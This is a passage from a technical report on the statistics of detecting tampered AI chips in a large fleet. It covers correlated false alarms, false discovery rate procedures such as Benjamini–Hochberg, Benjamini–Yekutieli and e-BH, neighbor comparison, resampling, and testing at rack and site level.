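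Firmware faults can also affect more than one site. In Meta's later training run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of storage failures to a bug in the drives' firmware. Any data center with the same drives and firmware could have the same problem, perhaps in the same week.

Other shared faults appear only at full scale. The servers in Lablup's cluster all saved their work to one storage system, usually at the same time. In 88% of 406 such bursts, at least 50 servers were writing at once. The average write request took about two seconds, of which it spent 93% waiting in a queue. Earlier tests on two to four servers had shown no such bottleneck. A verifier who calibrates a timing test on a handful of servers could miss this kind of delay completely. (Lablup's cluster keeps storage traffic on a separate network, so location pings there might have escaped it.)

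### What shared faults do to the alarm count

Suppose a benign event hits one of the fleet's 100,000-chip sites on one day in 1,000 and trips the alarm on every chip there, and nothing else causes false alarms. Each chip then has an α of 10⁻³. As before, the shared fault doesn't change the average, which is 100 false alarms a day at this site, but all 100,000 alarms arrive on a single day.

The event may not be rare nationally. If each of the 100 sites has its own such events, one occurs somewhere on 9.5% of days, or about 35 days a year. Delta's outages were about nine times as frequent as the events in this example, although not every outage would trip every alarm.

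The first problem is calibration. A verifier who watches one site for 100 days collects 10 million records, and there is a 90% chance that no event occurs in that time. Zero alarms in 10 million independent tests would put the upper 95% confidence limit for α at 3 × 10⁻⁷, but the true value is more than 3,000 times higher. The records are not independent because an event affects all of a day's records together, so the verifier has only 100 independent observations.

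Even a verifier who knows the true α is in trouble. On the day of an event, 100,000 chips have a p-value of 0.001. With q = 0.1 and 10 million chips, the BH limit at rank 100,000 is

0.1 × 100,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.001,

so BH flags the entire site. In an untampered fleet this happens on 9.5% of days, which makes the FDR 9.5%. That is within the 10% limit, yet the inspectors wake up to 100,000 false leads.

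Most shared faults are milder and trip only some of the chips. The **intra-cluster correlation**, written ρ, measures how strongly the signals of two untampered chips in the same rack or site move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. To see its effect, again score each of n chips 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Each score has the variance

σ² = α(1 − α).

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, each with a covariance of ρσ². So

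variance of the total = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The first part, nσ², is the variance for independent chips. Shared faults multiply it by the **variance factor**, 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For a site with n = 100,000 and ρ = 0.001, the factor is about 101.

A ρ of 0.001 is too small to notice when comparing two chips, or even two racks. If α is 10⁻³ and one chip raises a false alarm, the chance that another given chip at the site does so rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%. But the site has about five billion pairs of chips, and their small correlations add up.

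| ρ | Variance factor, rack of 72 | Variance factor, site of 100,000 | Standard deviation at a site averaging 100 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1.01 | 11 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 1.07 | 101 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 1,001 | 316 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 10,001 | 1,000 |
| 1 (the site-wide event) | 72 | 100,000 | 3,160 |

Suppose the site reports 300 alarms on a day when the verifier expected 100. If the alarms are independent, the standard deviation is 10, so the excess is 20 standard deviations and the verifier would be practically certain that something was wrong. If ρ is 0.001, the standard deviation is 100 and the same excess is only 2 standard deviations.

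Real failure rates vary this much. Meta's larger research cluster had roughly 2,000 servers and averaged 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, or about 390 failures in 30 days. If servers failed independently at a constant rate, the standard deviation would be about 20. The lowest and highest rates that Kokolis and colleagues report correspond to roughly 150 and 1,050 failures in 30 days, about 12 standard deviations below the average and 33 above it.

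### Why two standard deviations is not a probability

The variance factor gives only the spread of daily alarm counts, not the shape of their distribution. On a bell curve, a count at least 2 standard deviations above the average would occur about once in 44 days, but alarm counts with shared faults don't follow a bell curve. Two imaginary sites, both averaging 100 false alarms a day with a ρ of 0.001, show how much the shape matters.

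At the first site, α changes from day to day with heat and workload. It follows an exponential distribution, so it is usually low but occasionally several times its average. The site has 300 or more false alarms on about one day in 20, and 1,000 or more on about one day in 20,000. If α followed a bell curve with the same spread, a day with 1,000 or more would practically never happen.

The second site has about 97 independent false alarms on a normal day, and on one day in 1,000 a fault sets off alarms on about 3,160 chips. Its daily count has the same average and spread as the first site's. But the count is always either close to 97 or above 3,000, so a day with 300 alarms would be almost impossible without some new cause.

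The same 300 alarms are therefore routine at one site and suspicious at the other. A verifier that knows only the average and the spread can conclude only that such an excess occurs on at most about one day in five. To do better, it needs the site's history, which for rare events means years of records or records from many similar sites.

### Shared fault or coordinated tampering

A verifier can infer from a high count that something happened to a site, but not what happened. A firmware update can shift the readings of every chip at a site by the same amount, and so can an operator who alters every chip in the same way. Statisticians call this **confounding**: two possible causes have the same effect on the data, so the verifier cannot use the data to tell them apart.

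For the average reading at one site, the problem looks like this:

observed shift = benign shift + shift from tampering + random error.

If readings differ between chips by one standard deviation, the random error in the average reading for a site of 100,000 chips is about 0.003 standard deviations. With a million chips it falls to 0.001. The verifier then knows the combined shift from the update and tampering very precisely, but this one number doesn't show how much each contributed. An observed shift of 0.5 standard deviations could come entirely from the update, entirely from tampering, or from any mixture of the two.

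Adding chips also helps less in detecting a shift than their number suggests. Dividing n by the variance factor gives the number of independent chips that would be equally informative about the site's average. At a ρ of 0.001, a site of 100,000 chips is equivalent to about 990 independent ones, and no site, however large, is equivalent to more than 1,000.

How the verifier should interpret an unexplained shift depends mostly on how common benign faults and tampering are. Suppose each site has a benign site-wide event on one day in 1,000, or 365 events nationally in ten years. If an operator tampers with a whole site once in that period, the chance that a given site-wide alarm reflects tampering is 1 in 366, or about 0.3%, even with a detector that never misses a site-wide change.

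Maintenance logs can help distinguish benign faults from tampering. If they correctly explain 99% of the benign events and do not explain the tampering, about four benign events remain unexplained, and the chance that an unexplained alarm is tampering rises to about 21%. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) shows why such records are needed. It rejects a large public dataset of GPU measurements because the data lack the scheduler's record of when servers went down and why. Without that record, an analyst cannot tell whether an anomaly preceded a real fault or reflected a change in workload.

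Useful logs exist in industry. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) uses maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of over 1,000 GPUs. Each ticket gives the affected GPU, the type of fault and the time it occurred, but the closing time is sometimes missing, and some kinds of fault are not tied to a particular GPU. Kokolis and colleagues warn that people often blame the wrong component when a symptom has several possible causes, so even logs kept in good faith can contain errors.

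A dishonest log is the bigger worry, because the suspected operator usually writes it. An operator could invent a cooling failure, or wait for a genuine firmware update and tamper on the same day. The verifier should look for records the operator does not control. The chipmaker knows when it released an update, the power company knows about the surge, and anyone can check whether there was a tornado. Lablup's cluster is a partial model, because five organizations, including NVIDIA's Korean branch and the storage supplier, shared one monitoring system. Lablup says that none of them could have found the cause of the storage bottleneck alone.

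Comparison sites help distinguish the effect of an update from tampering that happens at the same time. Suppose readings at site A rise by 0.50 standard deviations after an update. At ten other sites with the same chips and update, run by other operators, readings rise by 0.30 on average, and the increases differ between sites by about 0.03. The update therefore explains about 0.30 of the rise at site A. The remaining 0.20 is more than six times the usual difference between sites, so something else probably happened there.

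An anomaly that appears at only one site can still be innocent. A cooling failure at site A, for example, has no counterpart elsewhere, so comparing sites won't explain it. Comparison also fails to reveal tampering if the same operator tampers with all the sites or someone has corrupted the firmware update itself, because every site then changes in the same way. To detect a corrupted update, the verifier would have to examine the firmware.

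Physical evidence can settle some of the remaining cases. Tampering with a whole site leaves many altered machines, so inspecting a small sample can reveal it. If an operator has modified half of the chips in a way that inspectors can recognize, the chance that ten randomly chosen chips all look normal is about 1 in 1,000. But a change made only in firmware leaves no marks on the hardware, and after a real power surge many of the seals will be broken even if nobody tampered with the chips.

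Laboratory analysis is often inconclusive. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers, choosing the cases that seem most worth studying. Mitra and colleagues report that the manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of these chips, and that another 7% were damaged in transit. The analysis takes many engineers several months. If the laboratory finds no fault in a suspicious chip, the operator has no proof that a defect caused the alarm, and the verifier has no proof of tampering.

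## Controlling false discoveries when chips fail together

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can keep the false discovery rate (FDR) below its limit even if untampered chips fail together, as long as their readings tend to rise together. But the FDR is an average over many rounds, and in a single round shared faults can push the share of flagged chips that are untampered far above that average.

### When BH still controls the FDR

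Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* that BH keeps the FDR at or below q × m₀/m, the same limit as for independent chips, if the readings satisfy positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Under PRDS, a higher reading on any untampered chip must never lower the probability that the other chips' readings are high. "High" can mean any event that a further rise in some reading could not undo, such as "at least 50 chips in this rack are above 4 standard deviations".

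Many shared faults meet this condition. For example, PRDS holds if one influence, such as heat, raises every reading and the chips are otherwise independent. If the readings are jointly normal, PRDS holds as long as no untampered chip's reading is negatively correlated with any other chip's. The tampered chips' readings can be correlated with one another in any way.

Routine scheduling can also break it. When a scheduler moves work from one rack to another, the first rack cools while the second warms up, so their readings move in opposite directions. Tests that look for both unusually hot and unusually cold chips are also a problem. If tampering makes a chip run hot, then on a cold day untampered chips look suspiciously cold, while tampered ones look closer to normal.

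A tamperer could deliberately break the condition by making altered chips report lower readings whenever their untampered neighbors run hot. BH protects against such manipulation when chips are independent, but it would not do so here.

A weaker guarantee survives. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, cite a theorem by Su (2018) under which the FDR is at most

q × (1 + ln(1/q)).

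For q = 10% this limit is 33%, and running BH with q = 2% lowers it to 10%. Su's theorem requires positive dependence only among the untampered chips. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, find this more attractive because researchers generally don't want to assume anything about cases where the null hypothesis is false. A verifier facing an adversary has even more reason to avoid assumptions about the tampered chips.

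Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, calls PRDS quite restrictive and notes that BH also appears to control the FDR for many important distributions that do not satisfy it. The proof of FDR control needs only one particular average to be no higher than 1, but that average depends on how all the chips behave together, which the verifier does not know.

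### Why the average may be little comfort

The notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* give an extreme example that satisfies PRDS, in which all null hypotheses are true and all the p-values are identical. The FDR is exactly q, but BH flags either every case or none. In the example fleet with q = 10%, the verifier would on average see no alarms on nine days out of ten and 10 million false alarms on the other.

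The site-wide faults described earlier have a similar effect on a smaller scale. They hit each site on one day in 1,000 and make BH flag every chip there. If there are also 100 tampered chips obvious enough for BH to flag every day, the list contains only those 100 chips on about 90% of days. On the remaining days it also contains at least 100,000 untampered chips, so at least 99.9% of the flagged chips are false discoveries.

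The FDR is still about 9.5%, but if nobody removes the tampered chips, inspectors receive 36,500 real alarms and about 3.65 million false ones over a year, so 99% of all alarms are false. The two percentages differ so much because the FDR weights each day equally, however many alarms there are that day.

Milder influences can also have large effects. Suppose a change in the measuring software affects the whole fleet and gives the readings of any two chips a correlation of 0.1. (The correlation between readings is usually higher than the correlation between alarms.) Over many days, each untampered chip's readings still follow the standard bell curve, and tampering adds five standard deviations. The next table shows what BH with q = 10% typically does when 100 chips are tampered with.

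| Shared influence that day, in standard deviations | Days at least this high | Tampered chips found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 56 | 1 or 2 | 3% |
| +1 | 16% | 71 | 12 | 14% |
| +2 | 1 in 44 | 87 | 180 | 67% |
| +3 | 1 in 740 | 100 | 250,000 | over 99.9% |

The false share is below 10% on the median day and, as the theorem guarantees, on average across all days. But about once every two years, BH flags a quarter of a million chips, because each additional false alarm raises its cut-off, which lets in more false alarms.

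Efron (2010), in *Correlated z-values and the accuracy of large-scale statistical estimates*, showed that when cases are correlated, the accuracy of counts and false discovery estimates can be approximated well from a single number, the root mean square of all the pairwise correlations. A verifier therefore does not need to know the correlation of each of the roughly 50 trillion pairs of chips in the example fleet. The root mean square is 0.1 in the table. It would be 0.01 if only chips at the same site were correlated, again at 0.1, because they make up just 1% of pairs.

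Correlation also complicates the calibration checks. Shi, Levinson and Whittemore (2007), in *Significance levels for studies with correlated test statistics*, cite Efron's observation that correlation can make the distribution of test results change shape considerably from one study to the next. A sloping histogram of p-values on one day may therefore reflect something that affected many chips that day, even when the calibration is right on average. The verifier should compare several days before recalibrating.

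### Limiting the bad rounds

A verifier can limit the false discovery proportion itself. The **false discovery exceedance** is the probability that this proportion exceeds some level γ. For example, an inspectorate might allow more than half of the alarms to be false in at most 5% of rounds.

The simplest way to do this is to run an FDR procedure with a lower q. If the FDR is at most q, the false discovery proportion reaches γ in at most a fraction q/γ of rounds. For γ = 50% and a limit of 5% of rounds, q has to be 2.5%. With 100 tampered chips and independent readings, BH then finds 43 of them instead of 56, a modest loss. The lower q also stops BH from flagging whole sites in the example above, because the cut-off for a list of 100,000 chips drops from 0.001 to 0.00025. A rarer site-wide fault with a p-value of 0.00025 would still get a whole site flagged, on about 2.5% of days.

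More elaborate methods put an upper limit on the share of false alarms in every possible list of chips at once. An inspector could then look at the results, choose the chips at one site or from one supplier, and still have a valid limit for that selection. Xu and colleagues show that a single theory, the e-Closure Principle, covers both these methods and FDR control.

Their theory also lets a verifier choose which error rate to control based on the length of the list. The verifier could decide in advance to control the FDR if the list has at least 20 chips and the family-wise error rate if it is shorter. This is useful because an average false share of 10% means little for a list of two or three chips.

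### The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction

If the verifier cannot assume positive dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli offer a correction that works for any dependence at all. The verifier runs BH as before but divides q by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For 10 million tests the sum is about 16.7, so a q of 10% becomes 0.6%.

The sum comes from a worst case for a single untampered chip. Divide the p-values from 0 to q into m steps of width q/m. A chip whose p-value falls in the j-th step can be on the list only if the list has at least j chips, so it adds at most 1/j to the false discovery proportion. The chance of falling in any given step is at most q/m on average across these steps, and the largest possible total contribution is therefore

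(q/m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

Adding this up over all untampered chips gives an FDR of at most 16.7q. Without the correction, the limit for q = 10% would be 167%, which rules nothing out because the FDR can never exceed 100%.

This worst case is unlikely in practice. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the dependence that produces it for a closely related test as "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice". A verifier who uses the correction accepts a stricter threshold mostly to guard against forms of dependence that ordinary faults would not produce, although a tamperer might try to produce something like them.

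For short lists, the correction is stricter than Bonferroni. With one flagged chip, its cut-off is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while Bonferroni's is 10⁻⁸ for a family-wise error rate of 10%. The corrected cut-off rises with the length of the list but doesn't reach Bonferroni's until 17 chips are flagged. Bonferroni also works under any dependence, so a verifier who expects to find fewer than 17 tampered chips would do better to use it.

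The correction also makes mass false alarms rarer, but not smaller. For a site of 100,000 chips, it lowers the cut-off from 0.001 to 0.00006. The procedure then flags every chip at the site only if a site-wide fault is rare enough to occur there once in 46 years. Across 100 sites, such a fault still occurs about twice a year.

Xu and colleagues developed a "closed" version of the procedure that never flags fewer cases than the original. On a standard dataset with 4,289 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, it raised the number of discoveries from 225 to 275. On another with 7,128 hypotheses, the number rose from 743 to 799. But the computing time grows with the cube of the number of tests. Testing 10 million chips would take about 10²¹ steps, or 30,000 years at a billion steps per second.

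Goeman's closed version of BH, which needs PRDS or a somewhat weaker condition, raised the number of rejections on the same two datasets from 1,139 to 1,214 and from 1,605 to 1,688. It gains most when many null hypotheses are false. BH already rejected more than a fifth of the hypotheses in those datasets, but only 1 chip in 100,000 in the example fleet has been tampered with. The closed version would be more useful for testing a small group of chips that the verifier already suspects.

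### e-values and the e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas avoid the correction by replacing p-values with e-values. An **e-value** is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet that somebody has tampered with the chip. If nobody has, the bet makes no profit on average, so a payout of a million dollars is strong evidence against the null hypothesis.

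Their procedure, **e-BH**, ranks the chips from the largest e-value to the smallest. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

m / (qk)

and flags the top k chips. To flag 100 chips in the example fleet with q = 10%, each needs an e-value of at least 10,000,000 / (0.1 × 100), or one million.

The proof takes only a few lines. If the list has R chips, every flagged chip has an e-value e of at least m/(qR), which means that

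1/R ≤ q × e / m.

Each false alarm adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, and 1/R is at most qe/m. The average of e for an untampered chip is at most 1, so each untampered chip adds at most q/m on average. With m₀ untampered chips, the FDR is therefore at most q × m₀/m. This bound holds however the chips depend on one another, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent.

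The most common way to build an e-value is to divide the probability of the reading if the chip has been tampered with by its probability if it has not. For bell-curve readings and a tampering shift of five standard deviations, a reading of z gives

e = exp(5z − 12.5).

A reading of 5 gives an e-value of about 270,000, and an e-value of a million requires a reading of 5.26. BH requires readings of only 4.75 to flag 100 chips. The assumed shift affects how much tampering the verifier finds but not the false discovery guarantee, because the e-value averages 1 for untampered chips whatever shift the verifier chooses.

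A verifier who has only p-values can convert them to e-values, but the conversion weakens the evidence. Wang and Ramdas give the formula e = 1/√p − 1. A p-value of one in a million becomes an e-value of 999, and an e-value of a million requires a p-value of about 10⁻¹².

The next table shows the average number of tampered chips each procedure finds in the example fleet when readings are independent. The extra protection isn't needed in that case, so the table shows how many fewer tampered chips are found when it is used anyway.

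| Tampered chips | BH, q = 10% | BH with Su's limit, q = 2% | Benjamini–Yekutieli | e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 56 | 41 | 31 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 760 | 620 | 500 | 530 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 | 7,100 | 7,200 |

With 100 tampered chips, the two methods that allow any dependence find a little over half as many of them as BH does. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration (2024)* also describes e-BH as conservative in practice, with an actual FDR often much lower than the target. Wang and Ramdas suggest multiplying the e-values by a "boosting" factor if their distribution for untampered chips is known. They consider factors between 1.3 and 10 common in simple settings, but the factor in this example is only about 1.1 without assumptions about dependence.

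Xu and colleagues' closed version of e-BH can flag cases when the original flags none. For the example fleet, it would lower the required e-value of one million by only a few percent, because nearly all untampered chips have e-values close to zero. It takes less computing time than the closed Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. The worst case would take weeks at a billion steps per second, but Xu and colleagues say the time is often much shorter in practice.

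The e-BH guarantee still depends on calibration. If the true standard deviation of the readings is 1.2 instead of 1, the e-value above averages about 245 for untampered chips. This multiplies the 10% FDR limit by 245, putting it above 100%, where it has no effect. A firmware update that raises every reading by half a standard deviation brings the average e-value for untampered chips to 12.

Some e-values need much less information. A chip's reply delay divided by the average delay of untampered chips is a valid e-value, so the verifier needs to know only that average, not how often long delays occur. But if the average is 5 milliseconds, an e-value of a million requires a delay of 5,000 seconds. This is an extreme case of the tradeoff between power and validity that Wang and Ramdas describe in the choice between p-values and e-values.

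e-BH doesn't prevent mass false alarms either. For the site-wide event that occurs on one day in 1,000, a valid e-value can be 1,000 on the day of the event and zero otherwise. The required value for a list of 100,000 chips is also 1,000, so e-BH flags the whole site just as BH does.

### Comparing a chip with its neighbors

The methods so far accept the shared influence and change the cut-off. A verifier can instead try to remove it. If a reading consists of

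shared influence + effect of tampering + the chip's own random variation,

then subtracting the median reading of the other 71 chips in the rack removes most of whatever they have in common. The verifier recalculates the p-values from the differences and runs BH on them.

Subtracting the shared influence can reduce false alarms and also improve detection, because readings vary less and the same tampering stands out more. In the example with a fleet-wide correlation of 0.1, BH finds between 24 and 100 of the 100 tampered chips, depending on the day, and sometimes raises 250,000 false alarms. After the subtraction, it finds about 65 every day with about 7 false alarms.

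However, this comparison misses tampering that affects the whole group. If an operator alters all 72 chips in a rack in the same way, the median rises as much as each reading and every difference stays near zero. If the operator alters 60 of the 72, the altered chips look normal and the 12 untampered ones stand out for their low readings. Altering a smaller share of the rack still shifts the median, just as widespread tampering distorts the empirical null.

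The verifier should therefore keep the medians it subtracts and test them separately. It can also choose comparison chips that the same operator does not control, but those chips will not share a cooling failure or other benign fault that affects only this rack.

Comparing chips within a rack removes only the effects that most of them share. A fault that affects one server with eight GPUs hardly changes the median of the rack's 72 chips, so all eight may still raise false alarms. Subtracting the median also doesn't correct for a fault that makes readings more erratic without shifting their center.

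Subtracting the neighbors' average also makes the differences negatively correlated, because a high reading on one chip lowers the differences for the other 71. The correlation is −1/71, or about −0.014, which violates PRDS. This is probably harmless in practice. Benjamini and Yekutieli report that for two negatively correlated bell-curve readings, a closely related test exceeds its target error rate only very slightly at the usual levels.

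### Resampling whole racks, sites or days

A verifier with a long record of days without tampering can use it to learn how false alarms cluster. The verifier simulates new days by drawing from the recorded ones, applies a cut-off and counts the false alarms. Repeating this many times shows how often a day with many false alarms occurs.

Chips that fail together have to stay together in each draw. According to Shi and colleagues, the standard practice in studies with many tests is to permute whole sample units. If the units are people, for example, all of one person's measurements stay together, which preserves the correlations between them.

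In the example of the site-wide event, the fleet averages 10,000 false alarms a day at an α of 10⁻³, all of them from these events. If the verifier simulates days by drawing single chips at random from its records, nearly every simulated day has between 9,800 and 10,200 false alarms. If it draws whole days instead, about 90% of them have none and the rest have at least 100,000, as in the real fleet.

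The verifier can then choose a cut-off that limits the number of days with too many false alarms. In the example with a fleet-wide correlation of 0.1, a cut-off of 4.75 standard deviations gives ten false alarms a day on average. To ensure that the expected number exceeds ten on no more than 5% of days, the verifier has to raise the cut-off to about 5.03, which lowers the detection probability from 60% to 49%.

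The main limitation is the small number of blocks. A year of records contains 3.65 billion chip tests but only 365 days. That is enough to estimate how bad the worst 5% of days are, but it gives almost no information about an event that occurs once in ten years. Drawing sites separately gives 36,500 blocks a year, and drawing racks separately gives about 51 million. But separate draws for each site break up faults that affect several sites, such as a bad firmware update, and separate draws for each rack also break up site-wide power failures.

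Blocks must also last as long as the faults. One memory error on the Delta supercomputer persisted for 17 days, so simulations that draw single days would not show how long such a fault can keep inspectors busy. With three-week blocks, the verifier would have only about 17 blocks a year.

A verifier could combine the methods by comparing neighbors to remove shared influences, running BH with a q of 2.5% on the differences, and using whole-day resampling to check how many false alarms remain on bad days. The table shows how each method performs on the example fleet with 100 tampered chips. The first five rows assume independent readings, and the last two assume a fleet-wide correlation of 0.1.

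| Method | Assumption about untampered chips | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH, q = 10% | Independence or PRDS | None: finds 56 of 100 | Rare rounds with almost wholly false lists |
| BH, q = 2.5% | Independence or PRDS | Finds 43 | Very rare site-wide faults still flag whole sites |
| BH with Su's limit, q = 2% | Positive dependence among themselves | Finds 41 | No guarantee if some readings move in opposite directions |
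| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Valid p-values, any dependence | Finds 31 | Stricter than Bonferroni for lists under 17 chips |
| e-BH | Valid e-values, any dependence | Finds 31 | Calibration errors can destroy the guarantee, and common faults still flag whole sites |
| Neighbor comparison, then BH | Neighbors share the same benign influences | Finds 65, but needs readings from the whole rack | Hides tampering that affects the whole group |
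| Whole-day resampling | Past clean days resemble future ones | Finds 49, and needs long clean records | Misses faults that are absent from the records |

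## Whether to judge chips, racks, sites or operators

Most of the examples so far involve testing single chips, but a verifier can also test whole racks, sites or operators. The best level depends on how the tampering is spread. One badly altered chip won't show up in its rack's average, while a slight change to all 72 chips in a rack may show up only in the average.

### The same tampering at three levels

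The simplest way to judge a group is to add up its standardized readings. If z₁ to zₙ are the readings of n chips, each in standard deviations above normal, the combined score is

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / √n.

This is **Stouffer's method**. Dividing the sum by √n gives an untampered group's combined score the same bell curve as a single chip's reading, if the chips are independent.

Suppose a tampered chip reads 7 standard deviations above normal. Its p-value is about 10⁻¹², far below the 10⁻⁸ threshold for BH to flag a single chip in the fleet. But the chip raises its rack's combined score by only 7/√72, or 0.8, and one in five untampered racks scores that high by chance.

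Suppose somebody alters a whole rack and shifts each of its 72 chips by 1 standard deviation. Testing each chip separately would almost certainly miss this, because the chance that any of the 72 reaches a p-value of 10⁻⁸ is about 1 in 7,000. But the rack's combined score rises by 72/√72, or about 8.5. BH with q = 10% requires a score of about 4.8 to flag one rack among 139,000, so it would easily detect this one.

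The next table adds a third case, a harmless shift of 0.02 standard deviations in every chip at a site.

| Level | Tests in the fleet | Score needed to flag one | One chip shifted by 7 | One rack shifted by 1 | Harmless site-wide shift of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 10 million | 5.6 | 7 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Rack | 139,000 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Site | 100 | 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 6.3 |

Testing sites instead of chips reduces the number of tests by a factor of 100,000, but lowers the required score only from 5.6 to 3.1. Averaging across a site's chips has a much larger effect, because a shift shared by all of them changes the site's score 316 times as much as it changes a single chip's score. This applies to harmless shifts as well as tampering.

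Testing at a level between chips and racks can also be useful. If somebody shifts all eight GPUs in one server by 5 standard deviations, the rack's score rises by 4.7, just short of the threshold for flagging it. Testing single chips has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of the eight. Testing whole servers works best here, because the server's score is 14 and the threshold is only 5.2.

A verifier can run BH separately on chips, racks and sites, giving each run a third of the 10% limit. The combined list still has an FDR of at most 10%. The chance of finding a lone chip shifted by 5 standard deviations drops from 27% to 21%, but this loss seems acceptable because the verifier can also detect altered racks.

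The score of 8.5 depends on the chips in a rack being independent. If their readings have an intra-cluster correlation of 0.05, the variance factor is 4.55, and the verifier has to divide the score by √4.55. That leaves 4.0, which is below the threshold of 4.8. A bigger rack wouldn't help enough, because at this correlation a shift of 1 can never score more than 1/√0.05, or about 4.5. If the verifier ignored the correlation and kept the same threshold, it would flag about 1,650 untampered racks a day. Subtracting the rack's median would remove the correlation, but it would also remove the shift caused by tampering.

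### Other ways to combine a group's evidence

Stouffer's method works best when tampering shifts every chip by a similar amount. **Fisher's method** adds up the logarithms of the p-values instead:

F = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

For independent untampered chips, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom and averages 2n, so an ordinary chip adds about 2 to the total. The chip that reads 7 adds 55. Extreme readings count for more than they do in Stouffer's sum, but one such chip in a rack of 72 is still not enough.

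The **Simes test** looks mainly at the smallest p-values. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the group's p-value is the smallest of

n × p(1)/1, n × p(2)/2, …, n × p(n)/n.

A group's Simes p-value is at most q exactly when the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, run on that group alone with limit q, flags at least one chip.

**Higher criticism** is for cases where a small share of the chips have moderately raised readings. For every possible cut-off t, the verifier counts the chips with p-values of t or less, compares the count with the nt it would expect, and divides by the standard deviation:

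(count − nt) / √(nt(1 − t)).

The largest of these values is the test statistic. Donoho and Jin developed the method in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) and borrowed the name from the statistician John Tukey. They studied how to tell whether a large number of averages are all zero or a small fraction are not. In that setting, higher criticism works wherever the likelihood ratio test does, even though the verifier doesn't need to know how many chips have been tampered with or by how much.

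Suppose somebody shifts 200 of a site's 100,000 chips by 2.5 standard deviations. The next table compares the methods, with the Fisher and Simes p-values converted to z-scores.

| Tampering | Score needed | Stouffer | Fisher | Simes | Excess that higher criticism finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip in a rack reads 7 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 6.4 | One chip at 7, with practically none expected |
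| All 72 chips in a rack shifted by 1 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 7.9 | about 2 | 36 chips above 1, with 11 expected |
| 200 of 100,000 chips at a site shifted by 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 55 chips above 3.5, with 23 expected |

In the last row, the excess of 32 chips is more than six standard deviations. Higher criticism tries many cut-offs and keeps the most extreme result, so its threshold is higher than 3.1. The verifier would have to find that threshold by simulation.

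Higher criticism can show that a site contains tampered chips without identifying them. Of the 55 chips above 3.5, about 32 have been tampered with and 23 have not. This is far too uncertain to conclude that any one chip was tampered with, but it is enough to justify an inspection. If inspectors can recognize the tampering when they see it, they would almost certainly find some by opening ten of the 55 chips at random.

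The method needs an accurately calibrated tail. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that higher criticism assumes a known null distribution. If the true standard deviation at the site were 1.2 instead of 1, about 177 untampered chips would read above 3.5, and the site would trigger an alarm every day. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) notes alternatives for a distribution that is unknown but symmetric. These would not suit location pings, whose delays are not symmetric.

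### Harmless differences and the size of the operator

A cable route 10 kilometres longer could cause the harmless shift of 0.02 in the first table. It would add a tenth of a millisecond to the ping delay, which is 0.02 standard deviations if delays between untampered chips have a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. A site with 100,000 chips would then score 6.3, twice the threshold for flagging it, and retesting the next day would give the same result.

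The test in this example correctly finds that the site's average differs from normal, but the verifier's null hypothesis, that nobody has tampered with the chips, can still be true. Chance is the verifier's main worry with 10 million tests, but it hardly matters with 100 tests on very precise averages, where harmless differences between sites determine which ones get flagged.

The verifier can fix this by counting the normal differences between sites as part of the random error. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.001, the variance factor for a site is about 101, and the score falls from 6.3 to 0.6. But the site's average would then have to shift by about 0.1 before the verifier detected it.

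With only 100 sites, it is also hard to learn which differences are normal. If the verifier ranks a site against 100 untampered ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, about ten times too high to flag a single site. More days of records would add little, because differences such as cable length don't change from day to day. At site level, the verifier will usually have to extrapolate or treat the score as a reason to ask questions.

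This problem affects large operators more than small ones. If the verifier assumes independence, the same harmless shift of 0.02 gives an operator with 1,000 chips a score of 0.6 and an operator with a million chips a score of 20.

Judging operators by raw alarm counts is also unfair. At a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁶ per chip per day, an operator with a million chips averages one false alarm a day, while an operator with 1,000 chips averages one about every three years. A rule that penalizes any operator with an alarm would in effect penalize operators for having more chips.

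A rule based on the share of chips flagged has the opposite bias. Suppose the limit is one alarm per 10,000 chips in a month. The large operator expects 30 false alarms and would need more than 100 to exceed the limit, which practically never happens if false alarms on different chips are independent. The small operator exceeds it with a single false alarm, which happens in 3% of months.

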